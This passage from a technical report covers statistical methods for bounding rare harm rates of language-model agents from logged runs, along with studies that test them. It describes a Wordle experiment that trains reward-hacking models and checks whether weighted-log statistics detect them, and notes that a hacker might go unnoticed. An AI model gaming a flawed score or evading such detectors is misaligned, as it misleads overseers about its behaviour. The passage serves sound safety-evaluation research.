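Hoeffding's inequality gives such a loose bound because its margin shrinks as 1/√n, while the margins of the three methods above Cauchy–Schwarz shrink as 1/n when no harm appears. The rule of three gives the tightest bound because it relies on the labels being yes or no. It loses that advantage once the log contains harmful runs with very different weights, because it counts each one at the maximum weight.

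### Approximate methods

The normal approximation and the bootstrap are popular because they usually give narrower intervals. Thomas compared methods on simulated data with a long upper tail, using 95% lower bounds on the average. The exact method's bound was never wrong in a million trials, so it was far too cautious. Student's t-test, which relies on the normal approximation, was cautious on small samples and approached the intended 5% error rate as samples grew. The bootstrap was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time.

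*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls methods like these "semi-safe" because they rely on an assumption that is false but often reasonable. It also notes that medical researchers rely on the bootstrap.

Those results are for lower bounds, and a long upper tail has the opposite effect on upper bounds. A sample that misses the tail has both a low average and a low variance, so the upper bound is too low. In the published-password example, about 90% of million-run logs contain no published password. The normal approximation then gives an upper bound of zero, so a method with a nominal error rate of 5% is wrong about 90% of the time.

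### Self-normalised bounds

Dividing by the total weight (self-normalising) keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, which makes it possible to prove a bound without capping the weights. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) proves such a bound for single decisions. The method keeps the recorded requests fixed, simulates new actions from the old policy to estimate how much the weights could have varied, and then corrects for the bias that self-normalising introduces.

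One test used 10,000 logged decisions with an effective sample size of 655 and was repeated 100 times. The paper's lower bound was considerably tighter than three other finite-sample bounds at low error probabilities. All four were below the true value every time, so none was tight. A fifth method, empirical likelihood, has a guarantee only for very large samples. Its lower bounds were close to the true value on average, but at small error probabilities they exceeded it more often than they should have.

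The proof assumes that each request has exactly one right action, as when a program sorts pictures into categories. Harm doesn't fit this assumption, because a request may have many harmless responses and several harmful ones. Kuzborskij and colleagues say their approach should also give upper bounds in principle, but they didn't need them to choose the best policy.

### Betting against a harm rate

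Several newer methods frame the test as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least v. If the claim is true, the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever the strategy. If the gambler does reach $20, the developer can reject v with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the smallest v that the developer can reject.

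After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ·(v − W·Y)

where λ is the size of the bet. A harmless run brings a small gain and a harmful run a loss. To avoid ending up in debt, the gambler must keep λ at or below 1/(W_max − v). At that limit, n clean runs multiply the money by about e^(n·v/W_max), which reaches 20 when v = 3·W_max/n. The most aggressive bet therefore gives the same answer as the rule of three.

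But the gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the run, and this gambler loses everything on the first harmful run of maximum weight. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) spreads the money over all possible bet sizes, a strategy that the information theorist Thomas Cover devised for investing in shares. This does nearly as well as the best fixed bet in hindsight. In the game above, it raises the bound for a million clean runs from 3·W_max/n to about 10.5·W_max/n, but it can cope with a few harmful runs without tuning.

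Betting methods work best when most weights are moderate but a few could be huge. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that assigns a new treatment to 1 patient in 5, but to only 1 in 1,000 within a small high-risk group. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, and the maximum is 1,000. An interval that scales with the maximum would be far too wide, while a betting interval depends mainly on how much the weighted outcomes vary. In their simulations, betting intervals were narrower than those from a simpler formula. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the same argument for using betting instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

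The methods of Waudby-Smith and colleagues and of Ryu and colleagues don't require a maximum weight, but they produce lower bounds on quantities that can't be negative. Ryu and colleagues say that upper bounds on such quantities are a harder problem, which they leave aside. The difficulty is that a very rare, very large value could always be missing from the data. To get an upper bound on harm, the developer has to use the mirroring trick, which with a clean log reduces to estimating the average weight. The error is then about 0.005 for a million runs with a second moment of 10, as calculated above.

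Ryu and colleagues tested their method by using it to choose among 48 policies on three data sets, with three sample sizes each. It was the best method or statistically tied with the best in all nine cases. Its margins over empirical Bernstein were small, and empirical Bernstein had the higher average in three cases. These tests were about choosing good policies, so they don't show how the methods compare at bounding rare harms.

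### Repeated checks and several candidates

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one calculation at a sample size that the developer fixed in advance. If the log is slightly too small, the developer might run the predecessor for another week and recalculate the bound, but each new attempt gives a bad candidate another chance to pass.

The betting game solves this problem because its guarantee holds at every moment at once. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) uses this property to propose "gated deployment", in which the old policy keeps running and collecting data until the bound shows that the new policy is better, and the new policy then replaces it immediately. The method also bets on the fact that the weights must average 1, but it needs a known maximum weight.

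*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes a similar rule for search engines. The system switches to a new policy when the new policy's lower bound exceeds the old policy's upper bound. It recalculates ordinary empirical Bernstein bounds after every search, but the theorem limits the chance of error only at any one time, so the chance of at least one error over a long period could be higher.

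Neither rule carries over well to rare harms. The equivalent would be to release the candidate once its highest plausible harm rate is below the predecessor's lowest plausible one. If the log contains no harms, the predecessor's lowest plausible rate is zero, and no candidate's rate can be below that. The developer therefore needs a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000.

Testing several candidates on the same log also raises the chance of wrongly passing at least one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* notes that this chance can double with two candidates. To avoid this, its method uses a fifth of the runs to pick a single candidate and the rest to test it. A developer with five candidates can instead test each at 99% confidence, which keeps the overall chance of error within 5%. For a clean log, this raises the bound only from 3·W_max/n to 4.6·W_max/n, so with a maximum weight of 10, all five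 could still pass.

### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the harm labels are correct. When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can distort the measured rate. The table shows what a large live test would find if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

| Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Flagged runs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.0 |
| 50% | none | 0.5 |
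| 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.8 |

In the last row, the grader correctly classifies about 99.9% of harmless runs, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Missed harm and false alarms can also cancel out. A grader that misses half of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 20,000 would give almost exactly the right harm rate.

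If s is the proportion of harmful runs that the grader catches and f is its false alarm rate, the developer can correct the measured rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

But the developer has to know f very precisely. To show that f is at most 1 in 100,000, they would need to check 300,000 runs already known to be harmless and have none flagged as harmful.

Weighting multiplies the effect of each labelling error. In a log of a million runs, one wrong label on a run with weight w changes the estimated harm rate by w/1,000,000. With a weight of 10, the change is 1 in 100,000. With a weight of 10,000, as for a published password, one false alarm raises the estimate by one percentage point, and one missed harm lowers it by the same amount.

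False alarms raise the bound, which makes it less useful but still valid. With a maximum weight of 10, the bound stays within a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the log of a million runs contains at most four flagged runs. A grader with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would flag about ten runs even if every run in the log were harmless, and the bound would be about 1.7 in 10,000. People can recheck ten runs in an afternoon, and they can clear false alarms this way provided that the recheck is part of the fixed labelling procedure and the developer counts any harm it wrongly dismisses as missed.

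Missed harms are more dangerous because they make the bound too low, and nobody knows which unflagged runs to recheck. As in a live test, the developer has to divide the bound by s, which gives 3·W_max/(s·n) for a clean log. With a maximum weight of 10, the successor passes only if s is at least 30%.

A clean log contains no known harmful runs on which to measure s, so the developer would have to plant some. If the grader caught 80 out of 100 planted cases, the 95% lower bound on s would be about 72%, but only for harms that resemble the planted ones. Alternatively, people could label a random sample of the log carefully enough that s is close to 1. With a maximum weight of 10, that sample would have to contain 300,000 runs, all of them harmless.

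## Can modelling or coarser descriptions of actions reduce the variance?

A certificate from a clean log takes about W_max times as many runs as a live test, so a developer can save data by shrinking the weights or the numbers the weights multiply. Researchers have tried predicting outcomes with a model, weighting situations instead of whole histories, grouping similar actions, and asking experts what would have happened. Each method replaces some of the data with an assumption, and a sampling bound doesn't cover errors in that assumption.

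### Predicting outcomes and correcting the errors

A doubly robust estimate starts from a model that predicts the chance of harm after each action. The developer averages the predictions over the candidate's actions and uses the weighted log only to correct the model's errors. Jiang and Li give the formula for a single decision. If g is the predicted chance of harm after an action, it becomes

estimate = candidate's average of g + log's average of W × (Y − g)

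Suppose a model of the disk example predicts harm in 0% of cases where the agent asks the user, 5% where it clears the cache and 30% where it deletes backups. From these predictions alone, the candidate's estimated harm rate is 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 8.25%. But the log contains 20 harmful deletions, compared with the 15 predicted, and 6 harmful cache clearances, compared with the 7.5 predicted. The correction is (5 × 5 − 1.5 × 1)/1,000 = 2.35%, which brings the estimate to the true figure of 10.6%.

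The standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.8. Perfect predictions would lower it only to about 1.75, because the model can't distinguish users who have a second copy of their backups from those who don't.

The method is called "doubly robust" because, when the developer has to estimate both the predecessor's probabilities and the outcomes, the result approaches the right answer as the log grows if either estimate is correct. If the log contains the true probabilities, a poor model of the outcomes makes the result less precise but not biased, provided the developer fits the model on different runs from those used in the correction. Jiang and Li fit one model on each half of the log, use it to correct the other half, and average the two results.

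For longer runs, they apply the formula at every decision, working backwards from the end:

V_t = v_t + ρ_t × (V_{t+1} − q_t)

Here q_t is the predicted chance of eventual harm after the recorded action, v_t is the candidate's average of that prediction over all possible actions, and ρ_t is the ratio of the two agents' probabilities. The last V is the harm label. On the problem of the weak car on a hill, with 5,000 runs of up to 100 steps, this method had smaller errors than plain or self-normalised weighting at all four levels of similarity between the policies.

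The gain is much smaller for rare harms. If the riskiest action does harm once in 100 attempts, perfect predictions reduce the variance of a single-decision estimate by only about 1%. A model trained on a million runs without harm will normally predict no harm anywhere, so the estimated harm is zero for any successor.

Knowledge from outside the log can help more. In the published-password example, a developer could write a rule that publishing a password is harmful. If the developer also knows that the candidate does this once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.1% even when the log contains no such run. But this estimate comes from the rule, and the log can't reveal harms that the rule leaves out.

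A doubly robust estimate is an average of independent terms, so it can still support a certificate if the maximum weight is known. But the certificate is hardly tighter, because a harmful run that the log missed could add W × (1 − g) to the total, where W is the maximum weight and g is the predicted risk. With a maximum weight of 10 and a predicted risk of 1%, the largest possible contribution falls only from 10 to 9.9. Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations instead. These approximations fail on a clean log.

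Using the model without the correction is riskier. *Bootstrapping with Models* tested a model of the environment with the wrong mathematical form, and its lower bound settled on the wrong value as the data grew. The error happened to be on the cautious side, but it could have gone the other way. The paper also gives an upper limit on the model's error, based on the KL divergence between real and simulated runs. For a harm rate, this limit is 2√(2 × KL), so guaranteeing an error below 1 in 10,000 would require a divergence of about a billionth of a nat. The paper recommends exact bounds from importance weighting when safety must be strictly guaranteed.

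### Weighting situations instead of histories

Two agents can reach the same situation by different routes, and the route may not affect what happens next. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to avoid multiplying ratios over a whole run. In its example, an agent moves around a circle. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability.

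Suppose that probability is 60%. The second moment of the weights is then about 1.17 for one step and about 5 million for 100 steps. But both policies spend the same share of their time at every point on the circle, so we can estimate the average score per step by weighting each step by its own ratio alone. The second moment of those weights stays at about 1.17 however long the run is.

In general, the weight for taking action a in situation s is

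(candidate's share of time in s / predecessor's share of time in s) × π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

This equals the average whole-run weight of all the predecessor's runs that reach s and take a. Nobody knows how much time the candidate would spend in each situation, so Liu and colleagues estimate the first ratio, w(s), from a balance condition. The average of w(s) times the action ratio, taken over recorded steps that lead into a situation s′, must equal w(s′). In a taxi simulation with 2,000 situations, their estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy. They also improved as runs got longer, while ordinary weighting got worse.

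The method relies on the Markov assumption that the current situation contains everything that affects the agent's next action and the environment's response. This holds in the taxi simulation, where the situation consists of the taxi's location, its destination and the waiting passengers. For a language-model agent, the situation is the whole transcript of the run, so the first ratio turns back into the product of all the earlier action ratios.

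The developer could replace the transcript with a summary, but omitting a relevant action can make the estimated harm rate too low. In the earlier example, skipping the tests does harm only when the backups are gone. If the summary leaves out the deletion of the backups, a skipped test gets a weight of 2.5 instead of 12.5. If skipping the tests after a deletion always does harm, the estimated harm rate is then 2.5%, while the true rate is 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

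*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise condition for merging two histories. Everything that follows must have the same probabilities after either history, under both the old and new policies. The paper applies this condition to programs that choose a set of recommendations one at a time. If each choice depends only on which items the program has already picked, not the order it picked them in, a set of ten requires calculations for 1,024 subsets instead of 3,628,800 orderings.

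A language model that sees the order of its earlier choices doesn't meet this condition. Xie and colleagues suggest always listing those choices in a standard order, which changes the model's behaviour. For certification, the developer would have to release the candidate with the same restriction, and the predecessor must already have had it when it produced the log.

The DICE ("distribution correction estimation") methods also estimate how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action, and they don't need the predecessor's probabilities. *CoinDICE* adds confidence intervals, but relies on the Markov assumption and on a set of functions that approximates the long-run value of each action. It mostly treats the approximation error as zero, but proves that this error is at most twice the largest gap between the true values and their closest approximation in the set. This bound guarantees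 an error below 1 in 10,000 only if the largest gap is below 1 in 20,000.

If the estimated ratios can take any form, that error can only raise the estimated value, which is the safe direction for a harm rate. Logs with no recorded harm are a bigger problem. CoinDICE finds its upper limit by reweighting the recorded data, so if every recorded label is zero, the limit is also zero and CoinDICE, like the bootstrap, would certify any candidate.

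### Grouping texts into tool calls

Many different texts can lead an agent to make the same tool call, such as a command to delete a folder. If only the call matters, the developer can use the ratio of the two agents' total probabilities of making that call, summed over all the texts they could write before it.

The table combines the disk example with the earlier one in which the two agents favour opposite opening words. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the opening does not affect the choice of tool.

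| Opening and tool call | Predecessor | Candidate | Weight of the text | Weight of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check", ask the user | 0.720 | 0.060 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| "The disk is full", ask the user | 0.080 | 0.540 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| "Let me check", clear the cache | 0.135 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 1 |
| "The disk is full", clear the cache | 0.015 | 0.135 | 9 | 1 |
| "Let me check", delete backups | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.56 | 5 |
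| "The disk is full", delete backups | 0.005 | 0.225 | 45 | 5 |

For one decision, the second moment is about 15 for the texts and 1.85 for the calls. After five such decisions, it is about 760,000 for the texts and 22 for the calls. The largest weight for one decision is 45 for the texts and 5 for the calls.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) proves that weighting by groups of actions is unbiased if the old policy sometimes produces every group that the new one does, and if an action affects the outcome only through its group. The first condition is easier to meet than ordinary support, which requires the old policy to sometimes produce every individual action that the new one does. *The Replay Gap* points out that a language model gives almost no probability to most of the exact texts another model would write, but both models may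 often make the same tool calls.

The second condition holds for an agent if the environment and the graders receive only the tool calls and if the software deletes the preceding text before the next turn. If the text stays in the transcript, it can influence later actions, so the developer can't ignore it.

The groups can also be too broad. Suppose both agents delete something in 5% of runs, and the developer puts all deletions in one group. Only 2% of the predecessor's deletions remove files the user needs, compared with 50% of the candidate's. The group has a weight of 1, so the estimated harm rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, while the true rate is 2.5%. Saito and Joachims' formula for the bias multiplies differences in outcome within a group by differences in weight, and both are large here. They also say the condition is hard to check from logged data alone.

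In their simulations with 10,000 logged decisions, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting was 1.4 times that of their method with 10 possible actions, and 12.4 times with 5,000. Leaving out some relevant features of the actions made the estimates more accurate, because the variance fell by more than the bias grew. On data from an online fashion store, their method beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of trials when it selected features automatically, and did about as well as ordinary weighting when it didn't.

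*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes newer methods that also accept bias in return for lower variance. Accepting bias may be worthwhile for choosing recommendations, but a certificate has to include a limit on it. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) groups actions using a model trained to predict outcomes. If the log contains no harm, such a model can't learn from it which actions are dangerous.

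### Estimating the probability of a tool call

The probability of a tool call is a sum over all the reasoning that could precede it, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling. The simplest way is to count how often the model makes the call. Averaging the probability of the call given each sampled piece of reasoning is usually more precise.

Counting works well for common calls. With 1,000 samples, the standard error for a 5% probability is about 14% of its value. But a call with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in those samples. If it never appears in the predecessor's samples, the ratio has a zero denominator. If it never appears in the candidate's, the weight is zero and the estimate omits any harm from that run. Errors also multiply across the calls in a run.

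The developer can use confidence limits to allow for sampling error. Suppose the predecessor makes a call in 50 of 1,000 samples and the candidate makes it in none of 1,000. A lower limit on the predecessor's probability is 3.9% and an upper limit on the candidate's is 0.3%, so the weight is at most about 0.08, rather than the zero estimated from the raw counts. A certificate can use such limits if the grouping is valid and the developer counts the chance that they are wrong towards the overall 5%. But the maximum weight must still hold for histories that aren't in the log.

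*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) groups texts by meaning. It samples possible continuations, uses a language model to list topics that divide them, and then uses a model to give the probability that each text belongs to each topic. This could work where no tool call defines the groups, but a text placed under the wrong topic would change the weights, and a sampling bound wouldn't account for that error.

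Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied grouping to a working language-model agent. They reduced each of the agent's replies to a choice of tool (none, web search, code or email) and a style (concise or detailed). Seven students used the agent and rated 280 of its replies. The estimated score was 0.30 for always using a tool and 0.04 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlapped.

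Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the old policy's probabilities, and their estimates for tool choice differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. They don't claim that their method gives an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. Their plan also keeps the language model fixed and changes only the choice of tool and style. A new model would write different replies within each group, which could break the condition that makes grouping unbiased.

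*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) combines grouping by meaning with a doubly robust correction. A language model grades fresh responses from the new model, and human labels on the old model's responses correct the grader. Ordinary weights are ratios that are nearly always close to zero for long responses, so the correction almost vanishes. *OTROPE* instead turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then weights the labelled responses so that, as a group, they are as close as possible to the new ones. In the basic version, a labelled response's weight is the share of new responses that are closer to it than to any other labelled response.

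In a simulation with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled responses, this method had the lowest average error of the methods compared. Its estimate is guaranteed to approach the right answer as the data grow, if either the reweighted responses or the grader's predictions become accurate enough. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate. If the new model sometimes publishes passwords and nobody has labelled such a response, the correction comes from the labelled response nearest in meaning, which may be harmless.

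### Asking experts about actions not taken

A human expert can sometimes judge what would have happened if the old policy had acted differently. Tang and Wiens (2023) call such judgements counterfactual annotations in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*.

Adding expert judgements about alternative actions to the log as extra runs can bias the estimate. Suppose half of all patients recover and half don't, whatever the treatment, and the log has one patient of each type. If an expert also judges that the patient who recovered would have done so under another treatment, the log then has two recoveries in three entries, and the estimated recovery rate is 67% instead of 50%.

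Tang and Wiens instead give each recorded decision a total weight of 1 and divide it between the real outcome and the annotations. If experts annotate every alternative, the ratios disappear, and each decision contributes

sum over all actions of (candidate's probability of the action × its recorded or annotated outcome)

In the disk example, suppose the predecessor asked the user and no harm followed. An expert judges that clearing the cache would have been harmless and deleting the backups harmful. The run then contributes 0.60 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. In longer runs, the expert has to predict how the run would end if the candidate took the alternative action and then continued. Tang and Wiens admit that this may be impossible in practice, so they also tested annotations that assume the old policy continues.

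The experiments used a simulator of sepsis patients, with outcomes between −1 and 1 and 50 data sets of 1,000 runs each. The annotations came from the simulator, not from human experts.

| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision weighting without annotations | 0.113 | 77 |
| Annotations added as extra runs | 0.128 | 207 |
| New method, correct annotations | 0.013 | 994 |
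| New method, assuming the old policy continues | 0.070 | 994 |
| The same, after a correction from a fitted model | 0.028 | 994 |

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can't show whether the experts are right. It is the same in the last three rows, although their errors differ by a factor of five.

Suppose experts put the risk of deleting backups at 30% when it is really 40%, and make no other mistakes. The estimated harm rate for the candidate in the disk example is then about 8.2%, and more logs with the same kind of annotation wouldn't bring it closer to the true rate of 10.6%. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to know that the experts' errors lower the estimate by less than 1 in 10,000. An agent that writes text also has far too many possible actions to annotate them all, so someone would have to think of the dangerous one before it could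 be annotated.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam and Tang, 2024) found that imperfect annotations can give worse estimates than no annotations. It compares three ways of using them and recommends putting them only into the prediction model of a doubly robust estimator. Real outcomes then correct the experts' mistakes, but this correction uses the original importance weights, so it has the same high variance when harm is rare. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites work that uses language models as annotators, which would make it cheaper to annotate many alternatives. A developer would still need real outcomes to measure how often those annotators miss a rare harm.

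## What happened when the method was tried on language-model agents?

Two studies from 2026 applied importance weighting to language-model agents and compared the estimates with the agents' real performance. One used realistic tasks but only approximate weights, while the other used a word game simple enough for exact weights. Reinforcement-learning training also provides evidence, because developers routinely compute importance weights between two almost identical versions of a model.

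### Four sets of tasks

Liu and colleagues tested five standard estimators, and a learned simulator of their own, on four sets of tasks.

| Environment | Task | Logged runs | Average steps | Predecessor's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions by searching for facts | 512 | 6.4 | 12.5% |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated science tasks | 512 | 9.1 | 11.7% |
| ALFWorld | Household chores described in text | 256 and 744 | 29 | 3.5% and 5.8% |
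| WebShop | Buy a suitable product | 640 | 14.4 | 5.0% |

For HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, the candidates were versions of the predecessor that had been trained further. For ALFWorld and WebShop, the predecessor was the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the candidates came from a series that other researchers had trained for those tasks. Two of the logs also included runs by other models in that series, but none by the candidate itself.

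Liu and colleagues created agents of varying quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each candidate's actions with random permitted ones. They then ran each version live between 64 and 128 times to find its true score.

The old and new agents behaved very differently. When half the actions were random, the logarithm of a run's weight reached an absolute value of 24 nats on HotpotQA, 18 on ScienceWorld, 35 on ALFWorld and 28 on WebShop. A difference of 35 nats is a factor of about 10^15.

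The study scored each method by rank correlation, which is +1 if the estimates put the agents in the right order, −1 if they reverse it, and about 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the right one. The table summarises six comparisons.

| Method | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | +0.82 | +0.67 | +0.90 |
| Self-normalised weighting | +0.48 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Learned long-run value of each action | +0.10 | −0.21 | +0.82 |
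| Predicted score, ignoring the candidate's actions | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| Plain weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 | +0.21 |

Plain weighting usually ranked the candidates in nearly the reverse of their true order, possibly because mixing random actions into a candidate gives every logged action at least a small probability. This can raise the weights even as the candidate gets worse. The doubly robust method produced one estimate with a magnitude of about 6 × 10^20, although the score being estimated can't exceed 1.

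The average correlation of +0.48 for self-normalised weighting is misleading. On ALFWorld, a single run held almost all the weight, so the correlation was zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the positive results elsewhere to ties that arose when many weights were too small for the computer to store and became zero.

### How the learned simulator works

The simulator and the candidate take turns. A small network compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. The candidate reads a translation of these numbers and chooses an action. A diffusion model then generates the numbers for the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it over 50 steps. Other networks predict the score and whether the run has ended. The final estimate is the average score over 32 or 64 simulated runs.

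While removing the noise, the simulator also nudges each observation to make the candidate's later actions more probable. A real environment doesn't do this, because its response depends only on what has already happened. If the formula used the full ratio of the two agents' probabilities, the nudge would average out exactly. Liu and colleagues leave out the predecessor's probabilities, which they treat as unknown, so the nudge can distort even a perfectly trained simulator. The nudge did help with ranking, since removing it cut the WebShop correlation from +0.90 to +0.30.

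### Good rankings, wrong rates

The simulator's average correlation of +0.82 is weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the six comparisons had only five points each, and the 95% interval for one of the ALFWorld comparisons ran from −0.91 to +1.00. For the other ALFWorld comparison, repeating the simulation with five different random seeds gave correlations between −0.50 and +1.00. The true order was also uncertain. The first three live scores on WebShop, 7.3%, 8.5% and 7.3%, differed by less than the sampling error of 128 runs.

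The five versions of each agent differed only in how many of their actions were random, so a method could rank them well just by detecting the randomness. Liu and colleagues found this problem in the standard way of learning the value of each action. For every agent tested, its estimates fell in a straight line as randomness increased, and its correlations were close to +0.9. After they removed this effect, the average correlation was +0.10.

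The simulated scores themselves were far from the truth. These are the results for the later of the two ALFWorld candidates, with 72 live runs for each version:

| Random actions | Live success rate | Simulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 78.9% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.8% |

The correlation here is +0.80, although the simulator estimated a 78% success rate for an agent that acted at random and never succeeded. All 25 estimates that Liu and colleagues list were at least three times the live score. One likely cause is that they repeated each successful run five times in the training data because successes were rare.

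A developer would also struggle to spot such errors from the log. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the simulator's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its final estimates. They note that they evaluated the ranking of the estimates rather than their exact values, and that they have no bound on the total error.

The study wasn't a clean test of importance weighting either. The predecessors mostly ran at temperature zero, where the real probability of each action is 0 or 1, but the weights used the models' ordinary token probabilities. Some logged actions also differed from what the agent had written. In one ALFWorld run, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there. The software replaced this with the permitted command "go to cabinet 1", mainly because both contain "go" and "to", so the weight used the probability of a command the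 agent had never chosen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios are only proxies.

### A word game with exact weights

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a much smaller experiment with exact weights. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The player was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, restricted to 156 words. This restriction made it possible to compute the probability of every possible guess, although doing so initially made training take about 150 times the usual computation.

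The log contained 2,000 games by a competent version of the model, with 15% of its guesses replaced by random ones. This gave every word a probability of at least about 0.001, so the ratio for one guess couldn't exceed about 1,000. The ratios multiply over six guesses, so a game's weight could still in theory reach about 10^18.

The author used the log to estimate a deliberately flawed score that gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. The real measure rewarded solving the word quickly. A model that raises the flawed score while getting worse on the real measure is reward hacking. Seven attempts to produce reward hacking through ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained models to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.

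The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the log, so 0.64 means about 1,280 games. The estimates are self-normalised.

| Candidate | Effective sample size | Estimated score | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild retraining | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Trained on a flawed score, but not hacking | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Degraded player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
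| Reward hacker, light training | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Reward hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Reward hacker that rarely solves games | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The author had decided in advance to trust an estimate only if the effective sample size was above 0.05. The three estimates that passed were within about 0.01 to 0.02 of the live scores. This shows that importance weighting can work on a language model when the probabilities are exact, the runs are short and the agents are similar.

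Two of the other four estimates matched the live score to three decimal places, while another was 0.12 too low. The matches were probably partly luck, because the live scores all lie between about 0.35 and 0.53, and an average dominated by a few games can easily land near the right value. If the outcome were a yes-or-no harm label, one dominant run would push the estimate close to 0% or 100%.

Without self-normalisation, the per-decision estimates for all four of these candidates were too low. For the hacker that solves more games, the estimate was 0.194 and the live score was 0.524. Such estimates are usually too low when a log lacks the runs with the largest weights.

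### Collapse shows distance, not harm

A low effective sample size did not work as an alarm, although the author first thought it might because all three reward hackers had a value of 0.00. The much better player fell below the threshold even though its real score was about twice the logged player's, and the degraded player passed with a real score about a third below that of the model it was trained from.

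Another candidate at first looked like a reward hacker because its real score fell by 0.051, but when the author repeated the training twice and used a less noisy test, the score changed by −0.002 and +0.002. The candidate's effective sample size was also 0.00, even though training hadn't made it worse at the real task.

The effective sample size doesn't depend on the labels, so a large improvement and a large deterioration can reduce it equally. It can also stay high for a much more harmful agent, as in the published-password example.

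The author then compared one of the hackers with a harmless model whose weights had a similar variance. Four of six statistics from the weighted log distinguished the two. But none passed the test set in advance, which required a statistic to track the gap between the flawed score and the real one sufficiently more closely than it tracked the distance from the logged player.

Another measure looked more promising: the share of a candidate's guesses that the logged player would hardly ever make except at random. This share was at most 5% for the harmless models, 12% for the degraded one and 15% to 16% for the hackers, but it was also 12% for the candidate that turned out not to be a hacker. The author suggests using it only to decide which candidates to test live first, and points out that a hacker using ordinary-looking words might go undetected.

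All the weighted estimates came from a single random seed, and every game lasted at most six turns. Longer tasks are harder, and the agents may also start choosing different actions early on. In *The Replay Gap*, when a stronger model took over early in a task, its actions differed from the recorded ones almost immediately.

### Ratios between nearly identical models

Reinforcement learning gives many more measurements. A model writes a batch of responses, and the training software uses them to update the model, often several times. After the first update, the current model differs from the one that wrote the responses, so the software needs the same ratio of new to old probabilities.

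Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured these ratios for 217,454 responses during training on mathematics problems. For a response of L tokens, the standard deviation of the log-weight was about 0.0304 × √L, or roughly 1 nat at 1,000 tokens and 3 nats at 10,000. A difference of 3 nats changes the weight by a factor of about 20.

If the weights are log-normal, a standard deviation of 3.04 nats gives a second moment of about 10,000. A million logged responses would then be only about as informative as 100 live ones. These two versions are separated by only a short stretch of training, while a new release may come after months of further training.

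The calculation is rough. Log-normal weights with this spread can average 1 only if the mean log-weight is about −4.6, but Mao and colleagues found means close to zero. Either the largest log-weights don't follow the bell curve, or the recorded probabilities weren't exactly those used to generate the text.

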